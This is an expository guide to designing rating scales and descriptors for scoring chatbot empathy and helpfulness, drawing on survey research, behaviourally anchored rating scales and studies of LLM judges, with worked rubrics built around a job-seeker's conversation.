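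The results on unusual ranges suggest that the cause is GPT-5-mini favouring certain numbers without fully adjusting them to the range. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently using it as a top mark even though it is only 80% of the way up the scale. On a 0–5 scale, it gave 5.0 in 78.9% of cases. Many of those answers probably deserved it, since the tasks included maths problems that the model could solve. Still, when about four in five answers get the top score, the scale can't separate the good ones from the very good ones.

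Telling the judge what earns the maximum and minimum scores helped. For maths problems on the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of scores that were more than 10 points off fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The instruction reserved the maximum for a "fully correct, perfect answer", which is clear for a maths problem but vague for an open-ended request. This suggests that judges of open-ended replies need fuller descriptors, although Kim and colleagues did not test any.

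Kim and colleagues had eight models answer the same questions, and the models ranked in the same order on all six scoring ranges they compared. A team that only wants to rank chatbots can therefore worry less about the range. A team that tracks a chatbot's score over time should keep the scale fixed, or re-score the old replies if the scale changes.

There is slight evidence that finer scales make LLM judges more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences and compared the results with human ratings. After all ratings were converted to a 1–7 scale, judges that had used 1–7 were off by an average of 0.51 points, and judges that had used 0–100 were off by 0.43. Part of this gap arises because the human reference was an average over many people, such as 4.4, which a judge restricted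 to whole numbers can't match exactly. The gain is too small to justify giving up descriptors, which would be impractical to write for 101 levels.

### Three grades or two

If long scales are hard to use consistently, it might help to use as few points as possible. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to support this. Experts and LLM judges checked AI-written research reports against specific criteria and graded each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between experts and LLMs, measured by macro F1, was between 0.53 and 0.57. Merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied" raised it to between 0.72 and 0.76. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

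The rise of about 20 points is much less impressive than it looks, because F1 goes up when there are fewer categories, whatever the quality of the rubric. For each grade, F1 combines precision (how often the expert agrees when the LLM gives that grade) with recall (how often the LLM gives that grade when the expert does). Macro F1 is the average over the grades. Suppose an expert and an LLM grade 30 criteria like this:

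| | LLM: satisfied | LLM: partially | LLM: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: satisfied | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Expert: partially | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Expert: not | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The F1 scores for the three grades are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.70, so macro F1 is 0.60. Merging the lower two grades raises macro F1 to 0.78, even though neither rater has changed a judgment. "Satisfied" stays at 0.70, but the merged grade gets 0.85 because the LLM and the expert each use it 20 times and agree on 17. Even an LLM that picked the three grades at random, each equally often, would go from 0.33 to 0.50.

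Weighted kappa, however, falls from 0.70 to 0.55 on the same 30 criteria. The expert and the LLM never confused the top grade with the bottom one, but that doesn't count in their favor on the merged scale. Komorita's ratings also became less reliable when he reduced them to two categories. A higher F1 is therefore not a reason to prefer two grades, though they may still be the right choice for a criterion that a reply either meets or doesn't.

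### The midpoint

On a survey question about attitudes, the middle of the scale usually means "neutral". Survey researchers have worried that a neutral option gives people an easy way to avoid thinking. Krosnick and Presser found mixed evidence for this, but they cite a study by O'Muircheartaigh and colleagues in which adding a midpoint made ratings more reliable and valid. Without one, people who belonged in the middle picked at random between the two nearest points.

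A reply can validate the user's disappointment not at all, a little or a lot, so a 3 on an empathy scale is a particular amount of validation rather than a neutral position between two sides. Anna and Ben gave the same 3 for different reasons because nobody had said what that amount was. Once the 3 has a descriptor, neither of them can use it as a default.

An odd number of levels is fine as long as the middle one describes a recognisable kind of reply. If the team can only describe it as "neither good nor bad", the dimension probably has four levels, and the team should use four.

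### Words on every point or only on the ends

Many scales label only the two ends and leave the points between them as numbers. Krosnick and Presser report that ratings are more reliable when every point has a verbal label, probably because a rater who sees only a number has to invent a definition for it before applying it. Labels also work better when they divide the scale into roughly equal steps. A scale running "poor, good, very good, excellent, outstanding" puts every bad reply at one level.

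Labels in this research are usually a few words long, so it doesn't show how much a full descriptor adds. Vaugrante and Hagendorff provide slightly more relevant evidence, from LLM judges. Their shortest prompt gave a brief instruction and the scale, and their longest described every score. On the 1–7 scale, the longest prompt cut the average error from 0.68 to 0.50 points for toxicity, but only from 0.39 to 0.36 for sentiment. It also contained scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the descriptors. People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 against 0.86), so detailed guidance may help most when the meaning of the scale is least obvious, as is usually the case with empathy.

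A rubric needs to describe what each score means as well as the dimension being scored. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five LLMs score political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length, moved about 20% of texts into a different category (low, middle or high). The researchers then gave the models rubrics that broke each quality into parts, but the scores were just as sensitive to the scale. That makes sense, because a list of parts identifies what to look for but doesn't specify how much of it a text needs to score a 3.

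Some questionnaires present a statement, such as "The reply validated the user's emotions," and ask raters how far they agree. The same agreement labels conveniently fit every dimension, but Krosnick and Presser advise against them because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Across seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its opposite, while only 10% disagreed with both. A rater with this habit would agree that every reply validated the user's emotions, and probably also that it dismissed them. Labels that describe what the reply does don't give raters a statement to agree with.

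### Which number the scale starts from

The numbers printed beside a label can change how people interpret it. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, report a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated how successful they had been in life on an 11-rung ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to 5 for the others. On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% of people placed themselves between 0 and 5, but only 13% chose the equivalent rungs, −5 to 0, on the other ladder. People seem to have read the bottom rung as a lack of success when it was numbered 0 and as outright failure when it was numbered −5.

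They may also have disliked giving themselves a negative score, but this can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, the negative numbers raised students' ratings of their parents' success as well as their own. In a third, 22 students read about a man who had rated his satisfaction with his health near the bottom of the scale. Those shown his answer as a −4 guessed that he had visited a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, while those shown the equivalent answer, a 1, guessed 1.0.

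Negative numbers also affect LLM judges' scores. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, judges using a scale from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, though by less when the prompt described every score. Jo and colleagues found that adding or removing negative numbers affected toxicity scores far more than scores for sentiment or political leaning. The models appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic", so mildly toxic texts landed in the upper half of the scale. Unlike sentiment, toxicity has no natural opposite for the negative numbers to represent.

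All six dimensions, including validating emotions and giving unsolicited advice, are like toxicity in this respect. Their scales should start at the absence of the behaviour and use no negative numbers, as Schwarz and colleagues and Jo and colleagues recommend for qualities of this kind. A scale from −2 to 2 for validation would also encourage raters to use the negative half for dismissal, which has its own dimension.

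None of these experiments compared 0–4 with 1–5 directly, so it is harder to say whether the lowest score should be 0 or 1. A 1 could suggest "a little" when the annotator means "none", but the difference is probably small if the lowest level has a descriptor. Consistency across projects may matter more. A 4 was the best possible score in *HelpSteer2* but only the second best in its successor, so an annotator who had worked on both could easily confuse the two scales. The job-seeker's rubric uses 1–5, like Lend an Ear and the MITI. A higher score always means more of the behaviour, so a 5 for unsolicited advice is bad. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that reversing the direction of a scale also changes LLM judges' scores, so teams should fix the direction early.

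### When a dimension does not apply

In the job-seeker's conversation, only the third reply gets a score for usable advice, say a 4. If the form also requires a number for the first two, raters have to invent one. They might give both a 1 because those replies contain no usable advice, or a 3 to be neutral. The average would then be 2 or 3.3, and neither figure describes the chatbot's advice.

A "not applicable" option solves this, but raters can also use it to skip hard cases. Survey designers use filter questions to establish whether a question applies before anyone has to answer it. The rubric's question about whether the user wants advice can serve as a filter. Raters who answer no move on to the next dimension, while those who answer yes have to give a score. A rater who doesn't know enough about recruitment to judge the advice should have a separate way to say so, because the dimension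 still applies.

The team should also check agreement on the filter question. If one of two raters marks a reply as not applicable and the other gives it a 2, Krippendorff's alpha leaves that reply out because it has only one score. The statistic therefore misses a serious disagreement about what the user wanted, and it could be high even if both raters scored only a few of the same replies.

### Using only the levels that raters can tell apart

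None of this evidence establishes a best number of levels for empathy or helpfulness. A practical rule is to use only as many levels as raters can tell apart in a pilot. Starting with five makes sense because a team can later merge two levels without new ratings, but would have to score the replies again to split one.

A team can test two neighbouring levels, such as 3 and 4, by grouping replies according to which of the two scores one rater gave them, then comparing a second rater's average score for each group. If the second rater's averages are 2.9 and 3.9, the two raters are drawing much the same distinction. If they are 3.4 and 3.5, only the first rater is drawing it, and the team should rewrite the descriptors or merge the levels. A rise in exact agreement or F1 does not show that a merger was justified, since almost any merger produces one. If nobody gives a 1 for validating emotions,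 the pilot may have contained no cold replies, so an unused level does not prove there is a problem with the scale.

The dimensions don't all need the same number of levels, because the rubric never adds their scores together. The "encouraging elaboration" dimension might support only three levels: no question, a general question such as "How are you feeling?", and a question about something the user said. If raters can reliably separate only two levels, the dimension works better as a yes/no item.

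## Writing the descriptor for each score

The job-seeker's rubric needs 30 descriptors. It is better to write them from examples of behaviour than to start from the numbers, calling a 3 "adequate empathy" and a 4 "good empathy" and adding a few words to each. Personnel psychologists faced the same problem when they designed scales for rating employees, and in 1963 Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall published a method that starts from examples.

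### Collecting examples and sorting them twice

In Smith and Kendall's method, people who know a job well describe specific things they have seen someone do well or badly, called incidents. Researchers group the incidents into dimensions. A second group of people, who haven't seen the grouping, then sort the same incidents into the dimensions. This step is called retranslation because it resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. The second group also rates how good or bad each incident is. The researchers keep an incident if most people put it in the same dimension and gave it a similar rating, and they base the levels of the scale on the remaining incidents.

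For *The Development of Performance Evaluation Scales for First-Level Army Civilian Supervisors*, Sadacca, Kralj and colleagues (1994) asked 93 supervisors to write incidents and 66 others to judge them. Each judge received up to 160 incidents, so that at least 16 people would rate each one. The judges assigned each incident to one of 12 categories, such as "resolving employee conflicts", and rated the behaviour from 1 (extremely ineffective) to 9 (extremely effective).

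| Step | Incidents left |
|---|---|
| Supervisors write incidents in seven workshops | 841 |
| Researchers remove illegible, fragmentary, duplicate and overcomplicated ones | 600 |
| At least half of the judges choose the same category | 421 |
| The judges' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.333 or less | 325 |

The cut-off for categories is fairly lenient. An incident could pass even if half of the judges had put it in other categories, though 50% agreement is still well above the 8% or so expected if judges chose at random among the 12 categories. The cut-off for ratings has a clearer rationale. With 16 judges, a standard deviation of 1.333 gives the average rating a standard error of 1.333/√16, or a third of a point. Sadacca and colleagues also dropped two judges who had agreed with the majority on only 53% and 56% of incidents, compared with an average of 84%.

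Some categories lost far more incidents than others at the last step. 26 of the 29 incidents about employees' health and safety remained, but only 9 of the 19 about resolving conflicts. The judges could tell that an incident was about handling a conflict but disagreed about how well the supervisor had handled it. They also most often named conflict resolution and personal counselling as hard to rate. The numbers are small, but a team should probably expect similar trouble with empathy and collect more examples for it than for a dimension such as usable advice.

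The middle of the scale was a bigger problem. Of the surviving incidents, 57% had high average ratings and about 40% had low ones, while fewer than 3% fell in between, because the supervisors wrote from memory and people remember striking behaviour. Sadacca and colleagues therefore had to write most of the middle descriptors as compromises between the high and low ones. In *Development of the Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for the Skills Demonstration*, Klieger, Kell and colleagues used about 430 incidents to build six-point scales for seven dimensions of job performance. They too modified statements to fill gaps between levels. A chatbot team can find middle examples more easily because it can take replies from logs instead of from memory, and unremarkable replies are probably the most common kind.

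Employers also use anchored scales to score job interviews. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) associates these scales with greater reliability and less bias in interviews, although researchers disagree about how much the anchors themselves reduce rater error.

### Retranslation with chatbot replies

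For a chatbot, the incidents are replies. The team can collect some from logs and ask counsellors, job coaches and people who have recently been rejected for a job to write others, both good and bad. The Army researchers threw out incidents that involved several aspects of supervision at once, but a typical chatbot reply combines several aspects of empathy or helpfulness. For example, "That's disheartening. Have you asked for feedback?" validates an emotion and gives unsolicited advice. Judges therefore need to sort single sentences instead of whole replies, which is easier as long as they can see the user's message.

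The Army's limit of 1.333 is a sixth of the distance from 1 to 9. The equivalent on a 1–5 scale is about 0.67. Suppose 16 judges rate two replies to the job-seeker for empathy:

| Reply | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry to hear that." | Three 1s, eleven 2s, two 3s | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| "You'll get there. You're clearly not a quitter." | Eight 2s, eight 4s | 3.0 | 1.03 |

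The first reply is a good basis for the descriptor of a 2. The second averages exactly 3, but no judge gave it a 3. Half of them seem to have read it as encouragement and half as a brush-off. A team that looked only at averages would mistakenly base its descriptor of a 3 on this reply.

Few teams will recruit 66 judges. With eight judges per reply, a standard deviation of 0.67 gives a standard error of 0.24, which is still small enough to tell a typical 2 from a typical 3.

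### A rubric for empathy

Retranslation shows which replies people consider better or worse, but someone still has to put the difference into words. For a short scale, a good approach is to have each level add one feature that a rater can point to in the reply.

The rubric below combines two of the six dimensions, validating emotions and demonstrating understanding, into one empathy scale. The sample replies answer the user's first message: "I didn't get the job. That's the fourth this year, and my partner has stopped asking how it went."

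| Score | Descriptor | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores the user's feelings, or mentions them only to dismiss them | "There are plenty of other jobs out there." |
| 2 | Expresses sympathy, but in a stock phrase that would fit any bad news | "I'm so sorry to hear that. I'm here for you." |
| 3 | Names a feeling that the user's words support | "That must be really disappointing." |
| 4 | Names the feeling and ties it to a detail the user gave | "Hearing no for the fourth time this year must be really disappointing." |
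| 5 | Does what a 4 requires, and also guesses at something the user implied, tentatively enough for the user to correct it | The reply above, followed by: "I wonder if it's lonelier now that your partner doesn't ask, or if the quiet is a relief." |

An earlier draft described a 3 on validating emotions as "acknowledges the user's disappointment, but in words that would suit any bad news". That description fits the sample replies for both the 2 and the 3 in this table. Raters now check whether the reply names a feeling, which is a more precise test. In its original first reply, the chatbot said that it was sorry and that job hunting can be hard. That reply now gets a 2 because it named no feeling.

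To reach the top level, a reply must pick up what the user implied and be tentative about it. "You must feel abandoned by your partner" might be right, but the chatbot can't know, because the partner may have stopped asking out of tact or because the user asked them to. A guess stated as fact earns no credit, and the reply stays at the level it would have reached without it. Truax's Stage 8 also required such guesses to be tentative.

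The descriptors also need a scoring rule for dismissal. The reply "Four rejections is disheartening, though everyone goes through it" names a feeling, ties it to a detail and then plays it down. Raters give it a 4 on this scale and a high score on the separate dimension for dismissing emotions.

The chatbot's second reply in the running conversation is harder to score: "So you did the sensible thing three times and got silence, and now it's quiet at home too." It mentions several details but never names a feeling. Under a literal reading of the table, it gets a 1, although it shows much more understanding than "I'm so sorry to hear that". The simplest fix is to add a note that a description counts as naming a feeling if it clearly conveys one, which raises the reply's score to 4.

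The drawback of the note is that raters now have to decide what a description conveys, and they won't always agree. This problem arises because the scale combines two dimensions. A reply can show an understanding of the facts without validating the emotion, or the reverse, and no single order of levels fits both cases. If a pilot finds many such replies, the team should score the two dimensions separately.

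### A rubric for helpfulness

The helpfulness dimension is giving usable advice. It first applies to the chatbot's third reply, after the user has asked whether it is worth requesting feedback again when three earlier requests went unanswered.

| Score | Descriptor | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes no suggestion about what the user asked | "You've been so patient through all of this." |
| 2 | Makes a suggestion, but names no action | "It's always good to be proactive about feedback." |
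| 3 | Names an action the user could take | "Yes, email the hiring manager and ask for feedback." |
| 4 | Names an action and fits it to something the user has said | "Yes, but phone this time instead of emailing, and ask only which requirement you didn't meet." |
| 5 | Does what a 4 requires, and also says what to do if the action fails | The reply above, followed by: "If they won't say, let it go and ask someone in your field to read your application." |

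The reply that gets a 3 is specific but recommends what the user has already tried three times, so a rater has to check the advice against the earlier messages to tell a 3 from a 4. Advice to stop asking would also count as an action if the reply said what to do instead. A clarifying question such as "Which of the four jobs did you want most?" gets a 1 here, even though it might be sensible, but raters can credit it under encouraging elaboration.

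The scale is easier to apply because raters don't need to know how recruiters behave, but this also means that a 4 doesn't show that the advice would work. For example, "Go to their office and refuse to leave until someone explains" could earn a 4 because it names an action and fits it to the user's unanswered requests, even though it would probably hurt the user's chances. The form therefore needs a yes/no item for such harmful advice, preferably answered by someone who knows about recruitment.

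Additional suggestions don't raise the score. A reply with ten tips gets the score of its best tip, and a score of 5 requires a single fallback. Without this rule, raters might treat a longer list as more helpful.

### Scoring one reply on both rubrics

Suppose the chatbot's third reply is: "That's frustrating. Phone this time instead of emailing, and ask only which requirement you didn't meet."

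The reply earns at least a 3 for empathy because it names frustration, which fits a user whose three requests went unanswered. It doesn't earn a 4 because it doesn't connect the frustration to anything in particular. The word "emailing" refers to what the user tried, but only as part of the advice. "Three requests and not one answer is frustrating" would have earned a 4.

The reply names an action chosen because the earlier requests failed, so it gets a 4 for helpfulness. To get a 5, it would also need to include a fallback.

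The reply has only 16 words, so neither score depends on length. The 3 for empathy may be appropriate here, because the user has just chosen to discuss the application and might not welcome a guess about loneliness at home. The scale measures how much of a quality the reply shows, and developers have to decide separately how much they want at each stage of a conversation.

### Levels that differ only by an adverb

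Several recent papers have printed full descriptors for empathy, though most studies of chatbot empathy have not. The descriptors' wording shows how difficult they are to write.

*ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to score conversations about ethically sensitive subjects from 1 to 10. A 7 or 8 for empathy means "good" empathy, a 9 means "very good" attunement, and a 10 means "outstanding" depth. *ComPASS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated chatbots that support users with tools such as music recommendations and a calendar. On its five-point helpfulness scale, a reply that "accurately" identifies the user's core needs scores a 3, and one that "precisely" identifies them can score a 4. The 4's added requirement of specific, actionable content distinguishes the two scores, but the change of adverb does not.

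Even a rubric with mostly concrete levels can have this fault. Yang and colleagues describe a reply that scores 3 for helpfulness as lacking "clear steps, examples, or structure", which raters can look for in the text. But on their scale for balanced support, a reply scores 4 if it accepts the user's emotions while gently offering another perspective, and 5 if it "highly balances" the two. A score of 5 also depends on the user becoming more open, which a rater may be unable to judge from the reply.

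Retranslation catches this fault only if judges score actual replies. If they only sorted the descriptors, the scale would look fine, because anyone can put "good", "very good" and "outstanding" in the right order. They would disagree when they had to decide whether a particular reply was very good or outstanding.

### Undescribed levels

The scale in *ETHICMIND* has ten scores but only five descriptions, for 1–3, 4–6, 7–8, 9 and 10. For empathy, 4, 5 and 6 all mean that the reply recognises emotion but expresses minimal empathy. A note adds that 5 and 6 are "acceptable", which separates them from 4, but a judge choosing between 5 and 6 still has to decide what the difference is.

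This makes small differences in the results hard to interpret. With GPT-4o as the judge, GPT-4o's own replies averaged 6.99 for empathy, and the same model with the *ETHICMIND* framework averaged 7.35. More replies may have crossed the described boundary between 6 and 7, or more may have moved from 7 to 8 for reasons the scale doesn't specify. The choice of judge had a larger effect. Replies from an older model, Llama-2-7b-chat, averaged 6.52 for empathy with GPT-4o as the judge and 5.40 with Claude Sonnet 4. Deng and colleagues attribute such gaps to calibration and point out that the systems compare similarly under both judges. This similarity is enough for ranking systems, but it doesn't clarify what a score of 6 means.

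A rubric can also describe every level and still fail to separate them. Huang and colleagues score how well a reply fits the user's preferences, including which tools the user likes. Their descriptors for 4, 3 and 2 all include the condition that the user neither likes nor dislikes the chosen tool. A rater who sees such a tool has to decide whether the reply is "highly consistent" with the user's preferences, "basically conforms" to them or only partly mentions them.

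### Several features in one level

*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a 2 for empathy to a reply that misreads or overlooks the emotional need, relies on toxic positivity, or puts factual advice before acknowledgment. Three replies to the job-seeker would therefore get the same score: "You must be furious with your partner," "Everything happens for a reason!" and "Ask them for feedback." A developer who sees a 2 can't tell which problem to fix. Only the first reply is purely a failure of understanding; in the job-seeker's rubric, the second would count as dismissing emotions and the third as unsolicited advice.

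Descriptors at the top of a scale can be hard to apply when they join several requirements with "and", because a reply may meet only some of them. For a 5, Zou and colleagues require that the reply validate both explicit and implied emotions, reflect the underlying source of distress, and keep a warm, non-judgmental tone. A 4 requires only that it validate the main emotion, show that it takes the user's perspective, and be supportive. A reply that picks up on the user's unstated loneliness but has a flat tone does more than a 4 requires but less than a 5. One rater may give it a 5 for the insight, and another a 4 because of the tone.

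Sometimes a level has to include several features, as with the tentative guess in the empathy rubric above. This works if the rubric has a rule for scoring replies that have only some of them. Huang and colleagues do something similar on their safety scale, where a 5 requires everything in a 4 plus active protection, such as removing the stigma from a sensitive topic, so a reply that meets the standard for a 4 but adds no protection is clearly a 4.

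### Rewards for warmth and length

Scoring qualities separately is of little use if one of them, such as warmth, raises every score. *ComPASS* gives a 3 for informativeness to a reply that is accurate but "lacks warmth." On its fluency scale, a grammatical reply gets a 3 if it sounds too formal, and a 5 requires the chatbot to catch the user's unspoken meaning and sound like a sincere friend. Raters who follow these instructions correctly will tend to give warmer replies higher scores on both scales, which resembles a halo effect.

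The published results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues report average scores for nine models that answered without extended reasoning, and the models rank in exactly the same order on five of the six dimensions (empathy, helpfulness, informativeness, fluency and safety). Better models may simply be better at everything, so this is weak evidence against the descriptors. One score can also change without another. When GPT-5.1 answered without tools, its informativeness fell from 3.54 to 2.99 while its empathy stayed at 4.15. Still, nearly all current models write grammatical sentences, so it is odd that these nine rank exactly the same on fluency as on empathy.

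*ETHICMIND* has a similar problem within a single dimension. A reply needs "clear added value" to score 7 or higher for empathy, and the examples given are warmth, attunement and reassurance. "I'm sure the next one will work out" is reassuring, but the chatbot has no grounds for saying it. Attunement is closer to what the scale is supposed to measure, and a reply can have it without warmth or reassurance.

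When a descriptor rewards length, the cause is usually a word such as "comprehensive" or "detailed". Zou and colleagues guard against this by telling the judge not to reward or penalise length, and by limiting the chatbot to 25 words per reply. The instruction alone might not be enough if a descriptor also requires comprehensive content, because the two rules would conflict.

### A top level that nobody should reach

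*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) used an LLM judge to compare replies from a companion chatbot. The judge's prompt describes a 4 for empathy as "extremely difficult to reach" and a 5 as "almost impossible to achieve". A 5 also requires that no better expression be imaginable. This wording was presumably meant to stop the judge from giving high scores too easily, a common problem with LLM judges.

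But these phrases describe how often the judge should use a score, not what earns it. If a judge obeyed them, the scale would in practice shrink to three levels, and a chatbot that improved a great deal might still get 3s. A judge might also ignore them, which would make them pointless. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a student preparing for an exam says all the memorising is causing a breakdown. One reply calls the memorising torture and offers to find some instrumental music. Their trained judge gave it a 5. The reply is kind, but it is easy to imagine a better one. One example doesn't show how often this happened, but it does show that a judge can still use a level described as almost impossible.

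The lower half of the same scale is better. A 1 is for a reply that takes the wrong approach and causes harm, a 2 is for the wrong approach without obvious harm, and a 3 is for the right approach with specific flaws. A rater can judge the approach first, and then the harm or the flaws. The scale could continue the same way, with a 4 for a reply that has no identifiable flaw and a 5 for one that also does something further, which the descriptor names.

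### Rewriting one level

The top helpfulness level in *ComPASS* combines several of these faults. It describes a reply that deeply understands the context of the user's needs, meets the core needs, anticipates what might follow from them, and provides "professional, comprehensive content that exceeds expectations".

Raters can't see how deeply a chatbot understands anything. "Comprehensive" rewards length. "Exceeds expectations" depends on what a rater expects, which differs between people and is likely to rise as chatbots improve. The one part that a rater could check is whether the reply anticipates a further need, so the new version keeps only that:

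> **5:** The response meets the requirements for a 4 and also answers one question that the user has not asked but will probably face when following the advice. Further suggestions do not raise the score.

For the job-seeker, that question might be what to do if the recruiter won't explain the rejection. Two raters could disagree about whether the user is likely to face it, but they would at least be judging the same sentence.

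The descriptor for a 4 also has to change, because the original already requires the reply to identify "derivative needs", which sounds much like anticipating what follows. If that phrase stayed, a reply with a fallback would fit both levels. The new 4 should cover only specific advice that suits the request as stated.

### Removing the descriptors

Descriptors are worth writing only if they change the scores judges give. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested whether they do, using questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The six judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They graded eight sets of answers to the same 12 questions under three conditions. Six sets came from the same models, one was blank, and one contained the official answers where these existed.

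In the first condition, the judges had the official answer along with the scoring criteria and levels. In the second, they had only the official answer. In the third, they had only the question and the answer to grade. The table shows how well they agreed on the six model-written sets, measured by the absolute-agreement ICC.

| What the judges had | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
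| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels did not measurably change how much the judges agreed. Scores rose slightly, by 0.016 of full marks, and the average gap between the highest and lowest scores for an answer grew from 0.122 to 0.145. Removing the official answer raised scores much more, by 0.074 of full marks, and on most of the questions where the answers had differed in quality, the judges could no longer separate them well. The exceptions were a maths question and a civics question, whose answers the judges could work out for themselves.

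An empathy rubric probably still needs descriptors. The judges seem to have gotten what they needed from the official answer, but the job-seeker's message has no official answer, and many different replies could be equally good. In that respect, a judge scoring empathy without descriptors is more like the judges in the third condition than those in the second.

The questions most similar to an empathy task were three writing tasks, two in Chinese and one in English. None had an official answer, so removing the criteria and levels left the judges with no guidance, and the second condition was the same as the third. The six models' essay scores differed by at most 4% of full marks, whether the judges had a full rubric, even one with 26 levels, or no guidance. Lin points out that the essays may have been equally good or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart, and that only human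 raters could settle which. No people graded any of the answers.

For the same reason, agreement figures can be low even when judges give similar scores. In the larger study that the experiment came from, Lin found an ICC of only 0.466 on six questions whose sources published no rubric, compared with 0.94 or more on the others. Yet the judges' scores for the same answer were about as close together as on questions with several levels. The ICC was low because nearly all the answers got similar marks, which can also lower kappa.

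Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity results are slightly better evidence for using descriptors to score subjective qualities, though they don't isolate the effect of the descriptors either. Neither experiment used conversations in which one person supports another.

The result suggests that a team could improve its rubric by adding a short note on each message in its test set, as a partial answer key. An official answer is specific to one question, while a descriptor such as "ties it to a detail the user gave" has to work for every conversation. For the job-seeker, the note would list the stated facts (a fourth rejection this year and a partner who no longer asks), the feelings the words support (disappointment, discouragement) and what the user may be implying (loneliness, or perhaps shame). Raters would still use the descriptors to choose a score, but they would have less to work out. The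 note would have to allow for other reasonable readings, or raters would penalise a reply that noticed something the note's writer had missed.

A team can also run Lin's comparison on its own rubric. It would need human-scored replies that people agree differ in empathy. The same judges would then score the replies with the descriptors and notes, with only the notes, and with neither. If the judges matched the human scores just as well without the descriptors, the team could shorten the judge's prompt. Human scorers would probably still need the full rubric.

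## Choosing example responses to illustrate the levels

A descriptor specifies which feature raters should look for, but not how much of it is enough. In the empathy rubric, a reply earns a 4 if it names a feeling and ties it to a detail the user gave. "Sorry, four is a lot" mentions the user's four rejections, but raters could disagree about whether "a lot" names a feeling. They can resolve such questions by looking at an exemplar, which is a sample reply shown with its score.

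People who score essays have the same difficulty. The annotators for *ICLE++* (2026), a study of essay scoring, disagreed about whether an essay with a clear but unstated thesis deserved a high score. They thought more labelled examples during training would probably improve agreement.

### Typical and boundary examples

A typical example is a reply that clearly belongs at its level. "That must be really disappointing" is a typical 3 for empathy. A boundary example only just belongs, such as the strongest 3 or the weakest 4. Boundary examples are most useful in pairs, one from each side of the line. This pair marks the line between 3 and 4 in the empathy rubric, and both replies answer the job-seeker's first message:

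| Score | Reply |
|---|---|
| Strongest 3 | "That must be so disappointing, and probably exhausting too. Job hunting wears people down, and it makes complete sense to feel discouraged." |
| Weakest 4 | "Disappointing, especially the fourth time." |

The response that scores 3 names several feelings, but it would suit anyone who had just missed out on a job. The response that scores 4 names only one feeling, but ties it to the fourth rejection. Warmth and length do not affect the score.

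Many people would prefer the reply that scores a 3. If that bothers the team, it should change the descriptors, because an example that contradicts them will confuse raters.

The pattern of disagreement shows which type of example raters need. If two raters often differ by two points or more, at least one of them has probably misunderstood the dimension, and typical examples should help. If they mostly differ by one point, they need pairs of examples that fall just either side of the boundary between two scores. The rubric should label these as boundary examples, since a rater who mistakes a reply that barely earns a 4 for a typical 4 might give a 5 to anything noticeably better.

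### Selecting the examples

Example responses should come from real chatbot output where possible. Responses the team invents tend to contain exactly the features in the descriptors, while real ones are messier. The team may have to include output from older or badly prompted models to find any responses that score 1.

Several raters then score the candidates without seeing one another's scores or knowing which system wrote each reply. With five raters, the results might look like this:

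| Scores | What to do with the reply |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Use it as a typical 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | Consider it as a strong 3 |
| 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Consider it as a weak 4 |
| 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | Discuss it, and perhaps clarify the descriptors |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Don't use it |

A single dissenting score is weak evidence that a reply is near a boundary. The team should check that the dissenter isn't generally more lenient or severe than everyone else.

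If the examples are for an LLM judge, the team can also choose replies that the judge scores incorrectly. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), two people with surgical knowledge independently scored 30 pieces of feedback without seeing the LLM's scores. When both gave the same score and the LLM gave a different one, the researchers added that piece to the rubric as an example, with at most two new examples per level.

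Each example also needs a written reason for its score that names the deciding feature. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide fairly good evidence for this in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*. They had an LLM score 500 pieces of narrative writing from each of three school grades on a 0–4 scale. When the prompt included examples with only their scores, weighted kappa between the LLM's scores and human scores was 0.700, 0.691 and 0.710 in the three grades. With a redesigned prompt that explained each example's score, it was 0.814, 0.845 and 0.886.

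The redesign also changed other parts of the prompt, such as adding an instruction to check whether copying or length could explain what the model saw. But when Xiong and colleagues tested both prompts without examples, the redesign raised kappa by only 0.05 to 0.09. As a rough estimate, explaining the examples accounts for the remaining 0.06 to 0.11. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for scoring with rubrics, leaves such explanations out by default, so teams that use it should probably turn them on.

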